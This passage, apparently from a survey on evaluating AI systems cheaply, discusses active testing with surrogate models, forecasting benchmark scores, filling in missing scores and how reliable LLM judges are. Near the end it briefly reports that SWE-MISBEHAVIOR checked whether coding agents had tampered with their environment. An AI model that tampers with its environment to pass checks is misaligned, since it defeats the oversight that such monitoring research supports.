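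Both the grouping and the division of labels reduced the error. On MMLU-Redux, with a 2B surrogate and a 9B target, labeling groups in proportion to their size gave 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, averaged over five budgets. The rule with the offset gave 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing the target's losses, gave 82.8%. Differences of two or three points may be chance, even with 3,000 repetitions. At 100 labels, the rule with the offset beat Neyman allocation, the theoretical optimum, by five points. Liu and colleagues chose the number of groups and the offset on this benchmark, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on a new one.

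These experiments provide little evidence about grouping answers by meaning. The models wrote free text, but every question had a checkable answer, so two responses counted as having the same meaning if a program extracted the same option from both. Essays and reports would need a separate model to compare meanings, and experts or a judge to grade them. Liu and colleagues left such open-ended answers to future work because errors in grading would be hard to separate from errors in sampling.

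### When the surrogate is confidently wrong

The method assumes that the target makes few mistakes where the surrogate always gives the same answer, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied mistakes that a model repeated in all 15 of its sampled answers. Semantic entropy distinguished these mistakes from correct answers about as well as chance. Larger models made fewer inconsistent mistakes, but about as many consistent ones. Models from different families seldom shared consistent mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of cases. In all of Liu and colleagues' main tests, the surrogate and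 target came from the same family, where shared mistakes are probably more common. A surrogate from another family might therefore put fewer of the target's mistakes in the zero-entropy group.

Letting the surrogate reason before it answers may make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With the 8B model on GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning and 65% without it. The models also made fewer mistakes when they reasoned, so the net effect on the choice of items is unclear.

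*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows how confident mistakes can affect the division of labels. The study used 19 systems that each answered 1,000 questions and cited evidence for their answers. People had already judged whether the evidence supported each answer. Liu, Zou and colleagues scored every answer with an automatic grader and sorted each system's answers into ten groups by score. They then compared dividing 250 labels in proportion to group size with dividing them by the spread that the grader's scores implied, with no offset.

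Using the implied spread lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by 49.5% in the best case, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst. In the worst case, the grader was almost certain that the answers in the top group were supported, and the rule cut the group's labels from 25 to five, although people had accepted only 77% of the group's answers. With an offset of 0.75, the group would have kept at least 15 labels.

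Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting by labeling items from each score group in proportion to the group's size. In their tests on three sets of human preferences between answers, random sampling without score groups had a squared error 7 to 62% higher than proportional sampling from the groups. However, their grader had to read the target's answers, so the target had to answer every item first.

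An evaluator can also estimate the spread from a pilot, a small first round of results. Shen and colleagues used one to decide how many times to run each task when a system's answers vary from run to run. This cut the variance by 13 to 34% on average, depending on the total number of runs. A pilot worked less well for expert labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues used about a fifth of their labels for one, and allocating the rest according to its results gave a larger error for all 19 systems than allocating them according to the grader's scores. Averaging the two allocations did better than using the scores alone for 17 systems, but the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true score only 88 to 94% of the time.

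### Turning questions into true-or-false statements

*Generative Active Testing* keeps the LURE weights but changes the question. Its method, GAT, applies only to multiple-choice questions. Because the options differ between questions, GAT turns each question into a true-or-false statement. Suppose a model is asked which deficiency causes scurvy and gives vitamin C a probability of 0.6 and vitamin D 0.3. GPT-4o then combines the question with the second most likely option to write "A lack of vitamin D causes scurvy", and the model gives probabilities for "true" and "false".

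Statements built from the option the model rated most or least likely made its mistakes easier to detect on some datasets and much harder on others. Using the second most likely option made mistakes slightly easier to detect on all three datasets, two of medical questions and one of school science.

Rewriting was not enough by itself. Selecting statements by ordinary entropy gave nearly twice the error of random sampling, averaged over the three datasets. The best of nine selection rules had an error about 40% lower than random sampling. It scores each statement by:

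U(x) = −½ · log p(true) − ½ · log p(false)

This score is 0.69 when the model is undecided and 2.31 when it is 99% sure. *Generative Active Testing* describes the rule as giving less weight to items on which the model is deceptively confident, but selecting in proportion to this formula would do the opposite. The rule may work because the score never falls below 0.69, which avoids extreme weights, much as the offset does in Liu and colleagues' method. Ordinary entropy falls to 0.06 when the model is 99% sure, which gives an item a very small chance of selection and a very large weight.

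The evidence for GAT is weaker than the 40% figure suggests. The result is an average over only ten runs, so at any one budget, chance alone would typically change the measured squared error by about 45%. It is also unclear whether the estimated score applies to the original questions or to the statements, and the two can differ in difficulty. On one of the medical datasets, the model was right on 59% of the questions but 64% of the statements.

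## Predicting a system's score before it is tested

Active testing reduces the number of labels needed, but the evaluator still has to write the items, run the target system and grade some of its outputs. Forecasting the whole score avoids all three steps. The forecast can draw on a description of the test or on the identity of the system, and researchers have mostly studied these two sources separately.

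### Forecasts from a description of the test

Park and colleagues built EVALCAST, a collection of 2,290 scores from published papers, each with a description of the test that produced it. A language model wrote these descriptions from the papers, covering the task, the data source, the scoring rule and anything that makes the test hard, but leaving out the test's name and all results. The scores belong to only two systems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so most of the variation comes from differences between the tests.

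GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points on 1,523 scores from papers published in 2025, after its training cutoff. Always predicting the average score gave an average error of 23.0 points, and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B had an average error of 19.6. Conventional regression models, which used a numerical summary of each description, were off by about 21.

An average error of 15 points is large. If a system's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from grading just six of its answers is also off by about 15 points on average. The forecast therefore can't replace even a small trial, but it is available before anyone has written a question.

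GPT-5 was better at ordering tests by difficulty than at predicting their scores. Park and colleagues compared pairs of parts from the same test, keeping the system, the scoring rule and the prompting method fixed. GPT-5 put far more than half of these pairs in the right order, and did better when the actual scores were further apart. Its accuracy on the pairs was nearly 20 percentage points higher than Qwen3-32B's, although the two models' average errors in predicting scores differed by only four or five points. Ordering is easier partly because an error that affects both forecasts equally cancels out.

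In one example, GPT-4o solved 65% of the word puzzles that callers to a radio show answer live and 6% of the harder ones that listeners have a week to solve. Forecasts made from descriptions alone were 68% and 14%. The forecast for the harder set was more than twice the real score, but a developer could still have used the forecasts to see which set left more room for improvement.

Developers could also use forecasts to choose a test's format. For a multiple-choice test modelled on MMLU-Pro, GPT-5 predicted that GPT-4o would score 86% with five options per question, 70% with ten and 60% with 25. GPT-4o's real score with ten options was 72.6%. Park and colleagues then changed only the number of options in 50 other test descriptions, and in every case the forecast fell as options were added. Nobody built these altered tests, so it is unknown whether real scores would fall as much.

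Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In 34 of them, the forecast was too close to the score of random guessing, which usually makes a forecast too low. In another 32, the forecast underestimated how mistakes build up when a task has several dependent steps, which makes it too high. No fixed correction would therefore repair both kinds of error.

The surrogate's stated confidence gives some warning of such errors. Park and colleagues had GPT-5 with a search tool forecast 79 results before search engines had indexed them. Its forecasts missed by an average of 14.1 points overall and 9.3 points on the 23 results for which it reported a confidence above 50%. An evaluator who trusted only those 23 forecasts would have discarded the other 56.

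People find the task hard too. Seven PhD students in language processing and machine learning each predicted 20 accuracy scores from the same descriptions, spending two to three minutes on each without looking anything up. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, while always predicting the average score would have been off by 21.7. GPT-5 did better than the students on the same items. The comparison included only seven people working quickly, so it is weak evidence of how well experienced test designers could do with more time.

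Forecasts for a test that is still being planned would probably be less accurate. The descriptions in EVALCAST come from finished papers, so they include details that a developer may not have decided yet.

### Forecasts from the name of the system

Shan and colleagues studied many systems instead of two. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the prompt described earlier, with a system's name and a few sample questions. Its estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences between systems on seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each. The prompt contained no results from those benchmarks.

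The estimates were less accurate at predicting the score itself. On 277 cases, each pairing one system with one benchmark, the typical error was 17 points, compared with 20 for guessing 50% every time. An estimate was as informative as four graded answers. On another 400 cases, from benchmarks that Shan and colleagues had not used to develop the method, the typical error was 13 points, compared with 25 for guessing 50%, and an estimate was as informative as eight graded answers.

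The system's name provided nearly all of this information. Given the name and the sample questions, Claude ordered 81.7% of system pairs correctly. Adding the provider, release date, surrounding software and reasoning setting raised this only to 82.0%. In a smaller test on 71 cases, hiding the system's identity increased the typical error from 14 points to 21, which is almost as large as the error from guessing 50% every time.

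Even someone who has never heard of a system can learn something from its name, which often contains a version number, a size or a word such as "mini" or "pro". Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to such features, the provider and the release date. It ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, about seven percentage points fewer than Claude, even though it could learn from other systems' scores. Claude had therefore learned something about individual systems that is not in their names.

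Claude's estimates also contained more than a general ranking of systems from weak to strong. Shan and colleagues first predicted each score from two measures of the system's general ability, calculated from its results on other benchmarks. Adding Claude's estimate reduced the squared error by 42%, though the two measures alone were a weak baseline, explaining only 22% of the differences between systems.

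### Prediction or recall

All seven benchmarks and all the systems tested on them are older than Claude's training cutoff of June 2026, so Claude's training data may include some of the scores it was asked to predict. Naming the benchmark in the prompt barely changed the error. This might mean that Claude was not recalling particular results, or that the sample questions were already enough to identify the benchmark.

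Systems released after the cutoff provide a stricter test. Shan and colleagues used a public table of scores from the research group Epoch AI, which includes 44 such systems. For older systems, the share of pairs that Claude ordered correctly was 16 points higher than that of a ranking by release date. For the newer ones, it was eight points higher. That eight-point advantage came entirely from pairs that matched a system from Anthropic or OpenAI with one from another developer. Within either group, Claude did no better than the ranking by release date.

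This drop shows that little of Claude's knowledge about individual systems carries over to new ones, though it does not prove that Claude had been recalling scores. On the new systems, Claude was only three points better than the regression, a difference that could be chance. The older model GPT-4.1 had a steeper drop. It predicted scores 21 points better than the release date did for systems from before its cutoff, but four points worse for later ones.

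Claude also had difficulty predicting scores on new benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, its estimates explained 49% of the differences between systems, but the systems' release dates alone explained 35%. Claude ordered pairs of systems correctly only two percentage points more often than release dates did, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. The prompt in this test named the benchmark but included no sample questions, so the full prompt might do better.

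EVALCAST reports a more favourable result: GPT-5 was almost exactly as accurate on papers from after its cutoff as on earlier ones. Its forecasts missed by 15.1 points on tests that first appeared in the 2025 papers and by 14.7 points on established tests. GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised the results on the new tests. However, it was forecasting scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the most widely discussed systems in its training data.

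The two studies suggest that a language model can predict how hard a new test will be for a familiar system. When the system is new, the surrogate has little information beyond the system's developer and release date. In a pilot with 13 cases of systems released from June 2026 onwards, Claude's typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for guessing 50%. The same lack of information affects a developer who wants a forecast for an unreleased model.

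### Adding real answers to the forecast

The evaluator can combine the forecast with graded answers as they come in. Shan and colleagues treat it as if it were four answers:

p = (k + 4m) / (n + 4)

Here m is the forecast after the shift towards 50%, and k is the number of correct answers among the n graded so far. A forecast of 0.9 shifts to 0.8, so it counts as 3.2 correct answers out of four. If the system then gets two of its first three questions right, the new estimate is 5.2/7, or 0.74.

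The table continues the example for a system that is right about two thirds of the time. The third column shows the simple estimate from the section on accuracy, (k + 1)/(n + 2), which uses no forecast.

| Graded answers | Right | Without the forecast | With the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A forecast that is somewhat too high improves the estimate at first, then makes it slightly worse. The forecast's weight in the estimate falls from 100% before the first answer to 11% after 31 answers, so even a bad forecast cannot distort the estimate for long.

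In simulations on public benchmarks, the forecast reduced the Brier score before the system's first answer from 0.250 to 0.221. After about seven answers, the starting point hardly mattered, and even starting from the system's true accuracy gave almost the same error. Shan and colleagues also tested the forecast on eight benchmarks that they had never used in development. It improved the predictions on five and made them worse on three, with no measurable difference overall.

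### The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition

Shan and colleagues developed their method for a contest AIMS organised at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each entry is a program that estimates the probability that an AI system will answer a question correctly, given the question's text and a description of the system. The questions come from benchmarks that the entrants have never seen.

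For each system and benchmark, the platform splits the questions into two halves, one for scoring the predictions and one for supplying graded answers. Questions from the second half arrive one at a time in random order, and the program either requests the system's result or skips the question permanently. It can request up to 31 results. The final score is the weighted average of Brier scores described earlier, and every pair of system and benchmark counts equally.

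AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open* allows entries to call language models during scoring and gives 20 November 2026 as the deadline for code. Before the deadline, teams could get feedback from trial runs on small samples of the hidden data. For the final evaluation, AIMS planned to test all entries on the same hidden sample and have the organisers assess each team's code and report.

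An entry can do reasonably well without a language model. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7,754-byte program that does not use the text of the questions. It starts from the system's average accuracy on public benchmarks, or from about 51% if it has no record of the system, and gives this starting value the weight of two answers. It then updates the value with the same kind of formula as above. In its only online run it scored 0.188, which is 24.6% lower than the score for always predicting one half.

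Almost all of that improvement probably came from the revealed answers. When Ergun and colleagues tested the program on 79 public pairs of systems and benchmarks, it scored 0.2003, slightly worse than the 0.1996 from starting every system at 50%. The past results therefore didn't help on average, although in 46 of the 79 pairs the program had only the overall average to start from. Relying on them more heavily, by counting the starting value as 32 answers instead of two, worsened the score to 0.229.

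In Shan and colleagues' trial runs, the language model's forecast clearly helped before the first answer. Over five runs with 39 different cases, it lowered the Brier score at that stage from 0.250 to 0.199 and improved the prediction in 33 cases. The overall scores are harder to interpret because each run used a new sample of only eight or nine cases, so differences between runs may reflect which cases came up. The final version scored between 0.130 and 0.181 in three runs, while an early version without a language model had scored between 0.158 and 0.170.

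In simulations on identical cases, which give a cleaner comparison, the parts of the program that used a language model improved the overall score by about 4%, from 0.2012 to 0.1924 (lower is better). The gain is small because the forecast helps most before the first answer, and the score at that point has a weight of only 0.1. Both teams' papers report only trial runs and the teams' own tests, not final results.

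### Filling in missing scores

Once a system has scores on a few benchmarks, an evaluator can predict the rest without knowing its name. The table of published results that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has entries in only 23% of its cells. Their method, BenchPress, predicts the others. It first converts each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), which spreads out scores close to 0 or 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts a score as:

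x = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The offsets show how far the model's and the benchmark's averages lie from the overall average. The numbers u₁ and u₂ describe the model, v₁ and v₂ describe the benchmark, and all four are fitted to the known scores. They capture patterns that the averages miss, such as a model that is unusually good at coding. Two numbers for each model gave the best predictions of hidden scores, and using more made the predictions worse.

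An analysis of the completed table found two main patterns. The first is general ability, meaning that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all the others. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for web search and competition mathematics.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by hiding half of each model's known scores, and the median error was 4.6 points. The completed table also ranked 84% of model pairs correctly on a typical benchmark, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart.

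Zeng and Papailiopoulos then looked for the five benchmarks that best predict the others. They chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, which together cover expert knowledge, programming contests and visual puzzles. These five gave the median error of about four points mentioned earlier, and a cheaper set gave 4.6. Both figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the benchmarks using the same table they tested on and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

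Counting known scores as perfect predictions matters more in their test on new releases. For each of 27 models, they fitted the method only to models released earlier, then revealed some of the new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But if a model has 25 scores in the table and ten are revealed, ten of the 25 errors are zero by definition, and the median of all 25 is the third-smallest of the 15 real errors. The typical error on the scores the method actually predicted must therefore have been well above 2.6 points.

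Even so, known scores are a better guide to a new system than its name. On Epoch AI's table, Shan and colleagues found that published scores on other benchmarks ordered 83% of pairs of new systems correctly, more than any language model they tested. The developer of an unreleased model would therefore do better to run a few cheap benchmarks than to ask a language model for a forecast. For a new benchmark, a language model is the better option because it needs only a description, whereas score completion cannot predict scores until several models have been tested on the benchmark (Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least eight).

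### Forecasting which research method will win

Researchers also use evaluations to choose between methods, such as two ways of training a model. They have to build each method before they can test it, and building it can take far longer than running the benchmark. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea.

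Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked language models which one had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one method published after the models' training cutoff. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on 51.9% of the pairs, even when given summaries of related papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, it was right on 77%.

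Prompted GPT-4.1 may have had some real ability that its sensitivity to the order of the options partly hid, although Wen and colleagues describe its result as no better than random guessing. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted its answer as wrong if its choice changed. Under this scoring, a model that guessed independently each time would be right for only 25% of pairs.

The comparison with people covers only 45 pairs from language processing. The fine-tuned system was right on 29 of them, while the majority vote of five experts was right on 22. The system also correctly predicted 21 of 33 results for ideas that had never been published, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

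Training also beat prompting in a later test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used pairs of methods from public leaderboards. Prompted GPT-5 correctly predicted the winner in 61.1% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for a fine-tuned model with only 8 billion weights. The training and test methods came from the same leaderboards and years, which probably helped the fine-tuned model.

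Prompted models do better when they can see exactly what will change. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 a program, its score and the code for a proposed change. The model correctly predicted whether the change would raise or lower the score for 82% of 269 ideas across eight machine-learning tasks. The open model Kimi K3 was right for 69%. Half the ideas were meant to make the score worse, but researchers normally propose only improvements, so predicting the direction may be harder in practice.

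Claude's predictions explained 49% of the variation in the size of the changes. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues calculate that running Claude's top-ranked idea would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. However, the share of variation explained differed greatly between tasks, at 94% for classifying toxic comments but only 39% for identifying dog breeds.

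Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five of their models underestimate large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, Claude predicted about 1.2. But any imperfect forecaster will show this pattern, because it cannot foresee every large change. Someone using the forecasts needs to know how large the real change is, on average, for a given prediction. The slope of that relationship is the share of variance explained (0.49) divided by the slope Bansal and colleagues report (0.61), or about 0.8. Claude's predicted changes were therefore about a quarter too large on average.

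Language models are also too optimistic when they forecast training runs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) gave language models the first part of a run's results and asked how much further the score would improve. The models' overall skill was close to zero. In about 105 cases where the best score never rose again, GPT-5.6 Sol still forecast a gain in 81% of its answers and Claude Opus 5 in 85%. LC-PFN, a small network trained to extend such curves, did so in 25%. The language models' forecasts would have given a developer little help in deciding whether to stop a run early.

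Outside machine learning, the results are even weaker. *SciPredict* (2026) asked leading models to predict the outcomes of natural science experiments. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025, and the models could not search the web. The models were right 14 to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

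## Where surrogates work and fail across tasks

Active testing with a prompted surrogate reduced the error in most of Berrada and colleagues' experiments, but in some, labeling randomly chosen items would have been more accurate. Several of these failures can be traced to a cause using their detailed results. Studies of score forecasts and of judges have found related weaknesses on other kinds of tasks.

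### Questions that are too hard for the surrogate

A surrogate that cannot answer the questions has little basis for predicting where the target will fail. MMLU was the hardest test in these experiments. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights got about 25% of the four-option questions right, no better than guessing, and choosing items with it gave about the same error as choosing them at random. For three stronger surrogates with 100 labels, the table gives the squared error as a percentage of the error under uniform sampling, for Llama 2 targets with and without solved examples.

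| Surrogate and its accuracy on MMLU | 7B target, no examples | 7B target, with examples | 70B target, no examples | 70B target, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (42%) | 80% | 86% | 129% | 123% |
| Gemma 3 4B (58%) | 64% | 49% | 74% | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B (65%) | 63% | 43% | 79% | 110% |

Llama 2 7B slightly improved the estimates for targets of its own size but worsened them for the 70B model. Gemma 3 4B improved the estimates for all four targets, although with 400 labels the error for the strongest target was 3% higher than with uniform sampling.

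The most accurate surrogate was not the best choice for the strongest target, the 70B model. That surrogate was the 70B model itself, so it shared all the target's mistakes, while Gemma probably made different ones.

### A weak surrogate and a strong target

A surrogate can also fail even when it is accurate at the task. When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the 7B surrogate was right 90% of the time. It still did worse than uniform sampling for the 70B target with examples, because its expected losses were almost uncorrelated with the target's actual losses (a correlation of −0.025). Removing the sentences with the highest losses did not help, so a few bad labels were not the cause.

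In the pool of 6,000 sentences, the surrogate was wrong on about 620 and the target on about 230. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one is wrong. A correlation near zero suggests that the surrogate shared most of the target's mistakes. Nearly all disagreements would then be the surrogate's mistakes, and labelling those sentences would only confirm that the target was right.

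The larger model was much better at predicting the smaller one's losses, with a correlation of 0.80 on the same test. Across the four classification tests, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.80 when the 70B model was the surrogate for the 7B model, and between −0.03 and 0.39 when the 7B model was the surrogate for the 70B model. Using a small surrogate for a strong target is therefore cheaper but less reliable.

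Surrogates can also fail when the target model is very poor. On the hate-speech test, the 7B target prompted without examples probably answered "yes" to almost everything. Its loss would then have been similar on most sentences, leaving a surrogate little variation to exploit. With 100 labels, all three surrogates did worse than uniform sampling, by 29 to 66%. The 50 examples in the surrogate's prompt seem to have used up half of those labels. With 400 labels, the results ranged from 9% better than uniform sampling to 7% worse.

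### Wrong labels

Active testing failed worst on film reviews, when the 70B model was the surrogate for itself. The squared error of active testing was 12% higher than that of uniform sampling with 50 labels and 3.4 times as high with 400. Uniform sampling needed fewer than 120 labels to match the error of active testing with 400.

Wrong labels explain much of this, because they produce large losses that LURE can weight heavily. The 45 sentences with a loss above 5 each had an expected loss below 0.04, so each was unlikely to be selected. The 136 sentences with a loss above 3 made up 1.4% of the pool but accounted for at least 27% of the target's total loss.

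Berrada and colleagues checked the labels of the 136 sentences by hand and found that 67% were wrong. Removing the 45 sentences with the highest losses reduced the problem, and removing all 136 solved it. However, about 45 of the 136 had correct labels, so the target really was confidently wrong about them. Removing these sentences also makes active testing look better, so the experiment does not prove that wrong labels were the only cause.

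An evaluator who is still buying labels cannot remove these items beforehand. An expert could recheck any label that produces an unusually large loss, but this finds only the errors that make the target look worse than it is. A less accurate surrogate may also be safer, since the 7B surrogate had slightly lower error than uniform sampling in the same experiment.

### How graceful the failures are

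Berrada and colleagues write that active testing "degrades gracefully", meaning that with a useless surrogate it does about as well as uniform sampling. In their published results, active testing with 400 labels had lower error than uniform sampling in 49 of the 60 combinations of five tests, four targets and three surrogates.

The failure could fairly be called graceful in six of the other 11 combinations, where the squared error was less than 8% higher than under uniform sampling, a difference that could be chance. In four, it was 28 to 40% higher, which is equivalent to discarding 22 to 28% of the labels. In the film-review case, the loss was equivalent to discarding more than two thirds of the labels.

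Eight of the 11 failures involved the strongest target, the 70B model with examples, even though only 15 combinations included it. A good estimate matters most for this target.

### Targets stronger than earlier systems

Statistical methods that predict a new system's score from older systems' results also work less well when the target is strong. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods for estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its results on 50 questions. The comparison covered 19 benchmarks, with results on every question from at least 84 models per benchmark. The simplest method averaged the new model's results on 50 random questions. The other ten also used the older models' results.

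When Zhang and colleagues split the models into old and new at random, all ten methods beat the simple average on more than half of the benchmarks. Choosing the questions carefully helped little, since a regression on randomly chosen questions did better than most of the more elaborate methods. The researchers then treated the weakest half of the models as old and the top 30% as new, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error of four methods in percentage points.

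| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT (based on item response theory) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The regression had learned from weaker models how a few results translate into an overall score, and this relationship did not hold for stronger models. A shortage of data was not the main problem, since the error for stronger models barely fell with four times as many questions.

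Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) still beat the simple average overall. It did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by 12.6% on average. It predicts the new model's result on each question from the older models' results, then uses the predictions only to adjust the observed average:

estimate = s̄ + ((N − n)/N) · (p̄_rest − p̄_sample)

Here s̄ is the new model's average on the n sampled questions, N is the number of questions in the benchmark, and p̄_sample and p̄_rest are the average predictions for the sampled and remaining questions. Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 questions right on a benchmark of 1,000. If the average prediction is 55% for the sampled questions and 58% for the rest, the rest look slightly easier, so the estimate rises to about 62.9%. Lowering every prediction by ten points would not change the estimate, because it depends only on the difference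 between the two averages.

AIPW's benefit for stronger models shrank to about 2% with 200 questions. Doubling the random sample from 50 to 100 questions reduced the error to 3.1 points, lower than AIPW's error with 50. AIPW also helped less when a new model's pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from those of the older models. A language model's forecasts are likewise less accurate for systems released after its training cutoff.

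### Single questions and whole systems

Choosing items requires predictions about single questions, which language models make less accurately than predictions about whole systems. Shan and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 estimate the accuracy of different systems and rate how difficult each question would be for a typical system. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, while its ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions. The exception was a test of factual recall called ikp. These figures are squared correlations, corrected for noise in the measured results. They come from a second comparison on a fuller set of results, which Shan and colleagues ran after a first attempt on sparse data did not meet the standard they had set.

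Simulations of their competition entry also showed the gap. Before a system's first answer, the question ratings alone lowered the Brier score by 0.006, while the estimate of the system's accuracy lowered it by 0.029.

A surrogate can give a useful first estimate of a system's score and still be unreliable for choosing which answers an expert should check. This is possibly because the language model may have learned a well-known system's public record in training, but has to estimate a new question's difficulty from the text.

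### Subject areas

The subject of a test seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for forecasts of whole scores. Park and colleagues broke down the errors of GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B by category, using test descriptions from papers published in 2025. Some tests belong to more than one category.

| Category | Scores | GPT-5, average error | GPT-5, correlation | Qwen3-32B, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
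| Multilingual | 60 | 12.0 | 0.78 | 17.9 |
| Knowledge | 970 | 14.5 | 0.68 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning | 1,100 | 14.8 | 0.67 | 19.5 |
| Mathematics | 131 | 15.0 | 0.74 | 21.4 |
| Coding | 170 | 15.1 | 0.73 | 20.4 |
| Following instructions | 382 | 15.5 | 0.66 | 20.7 |
| Safety | 63 | 15.8 | 0.74 | 19.6 |

GPT-5's average errors for the task categories are all within four points of one another. The categories with the smallest and largest errors contain the fewest scores, and chance could easily shift an average over 60 scores by one or two points. GPT-5's forecasts correlated more strongly with the real scores for mathematics and coding tests than for knowledge and reasoning tests, even though its average errors for mathematics and coding were slightly larger.

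A task's structure may be a better warning sign of large prediction errors than its subject. Among the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy, 35 came from tests where it was unclear how well random guessing would do, 27 from tasks with several dependent steps, and 13 from tests whose builders had deliberately selected difficult items. In 22 of the 100 cases, GPT-5's prediction rested on the false assumption that a system's general ability would carry over to the task. Park and colleagues do not report how common these features are among the more accurate predictions, so the counts do not show how much each one raises the risk of a large error.

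Forecasts based on a system's name also varied in accuracy between benchmarks. On eight benchmarks that Shan and colleagues had not used in development, their effect on the Brier score before the first answer ranged from an improvement of 0.059 to a worsening of 0.056.

### Judges on different tasks

A judge's accuracy depends more clearly on the task. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, each with one correct answer and one with a subtle mistake. Judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct answer both times, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs. GPT-4o succeeded on 75% of the pairs in mathematics, 60% in coding, 54% in reasoning and 51% in knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, reached 81% overall at its highest reasoning setting, but only 68% on knowledge.

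Models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the same problems. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the answer pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. All four models compared were better at judging than solving in mathematics, but the reverse was true in coding, so an evaluator cannot assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

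Newer judges are much stronger, but long outputs are still difficult for them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models whether an output met one specific requirement. The outputs were research reports, averaging 7,100 tokens, and complete logs of coding agents' work, averaging 49,400. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for the human annotators and five of the models.

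| Judge | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |

The best judges came close to the human annotators on both tasks. The small model's drop in accuracy matters more to someone who wants a cheap surrogate. Qwen3.5-9B was within seven points of the best judge on reports but almost 18 points behind on coding logs. Length may not be the only reason for the wider gap, because the logs also differ from the reports in content. Real rubrics may also be harder to apply than the ones tested, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

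Judges are also much less accurate on some questions about an agent's work than on others. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had judges assess individual steps taken by agents that operate a computer. It reports macro-F1, which averages the accuracy measure F1 over the possible verdicts so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.0 on identifying what a step was trying to achieve, while humans scored 98.4. It scored 61.9 on whether the agent's aim was feasible, where humans scored 91.6, and 74.7 on whether a step made progress, where humans scored 94.1. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that feasibility and progress are more subjective, but this can't fully explain the model's lower scores, because humans scored above 90 on both.

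*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared three judges with human annotators on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether an agent had tampered with its environment. The judges did poorly at assessing whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking everything it did.

### Long agent tasks

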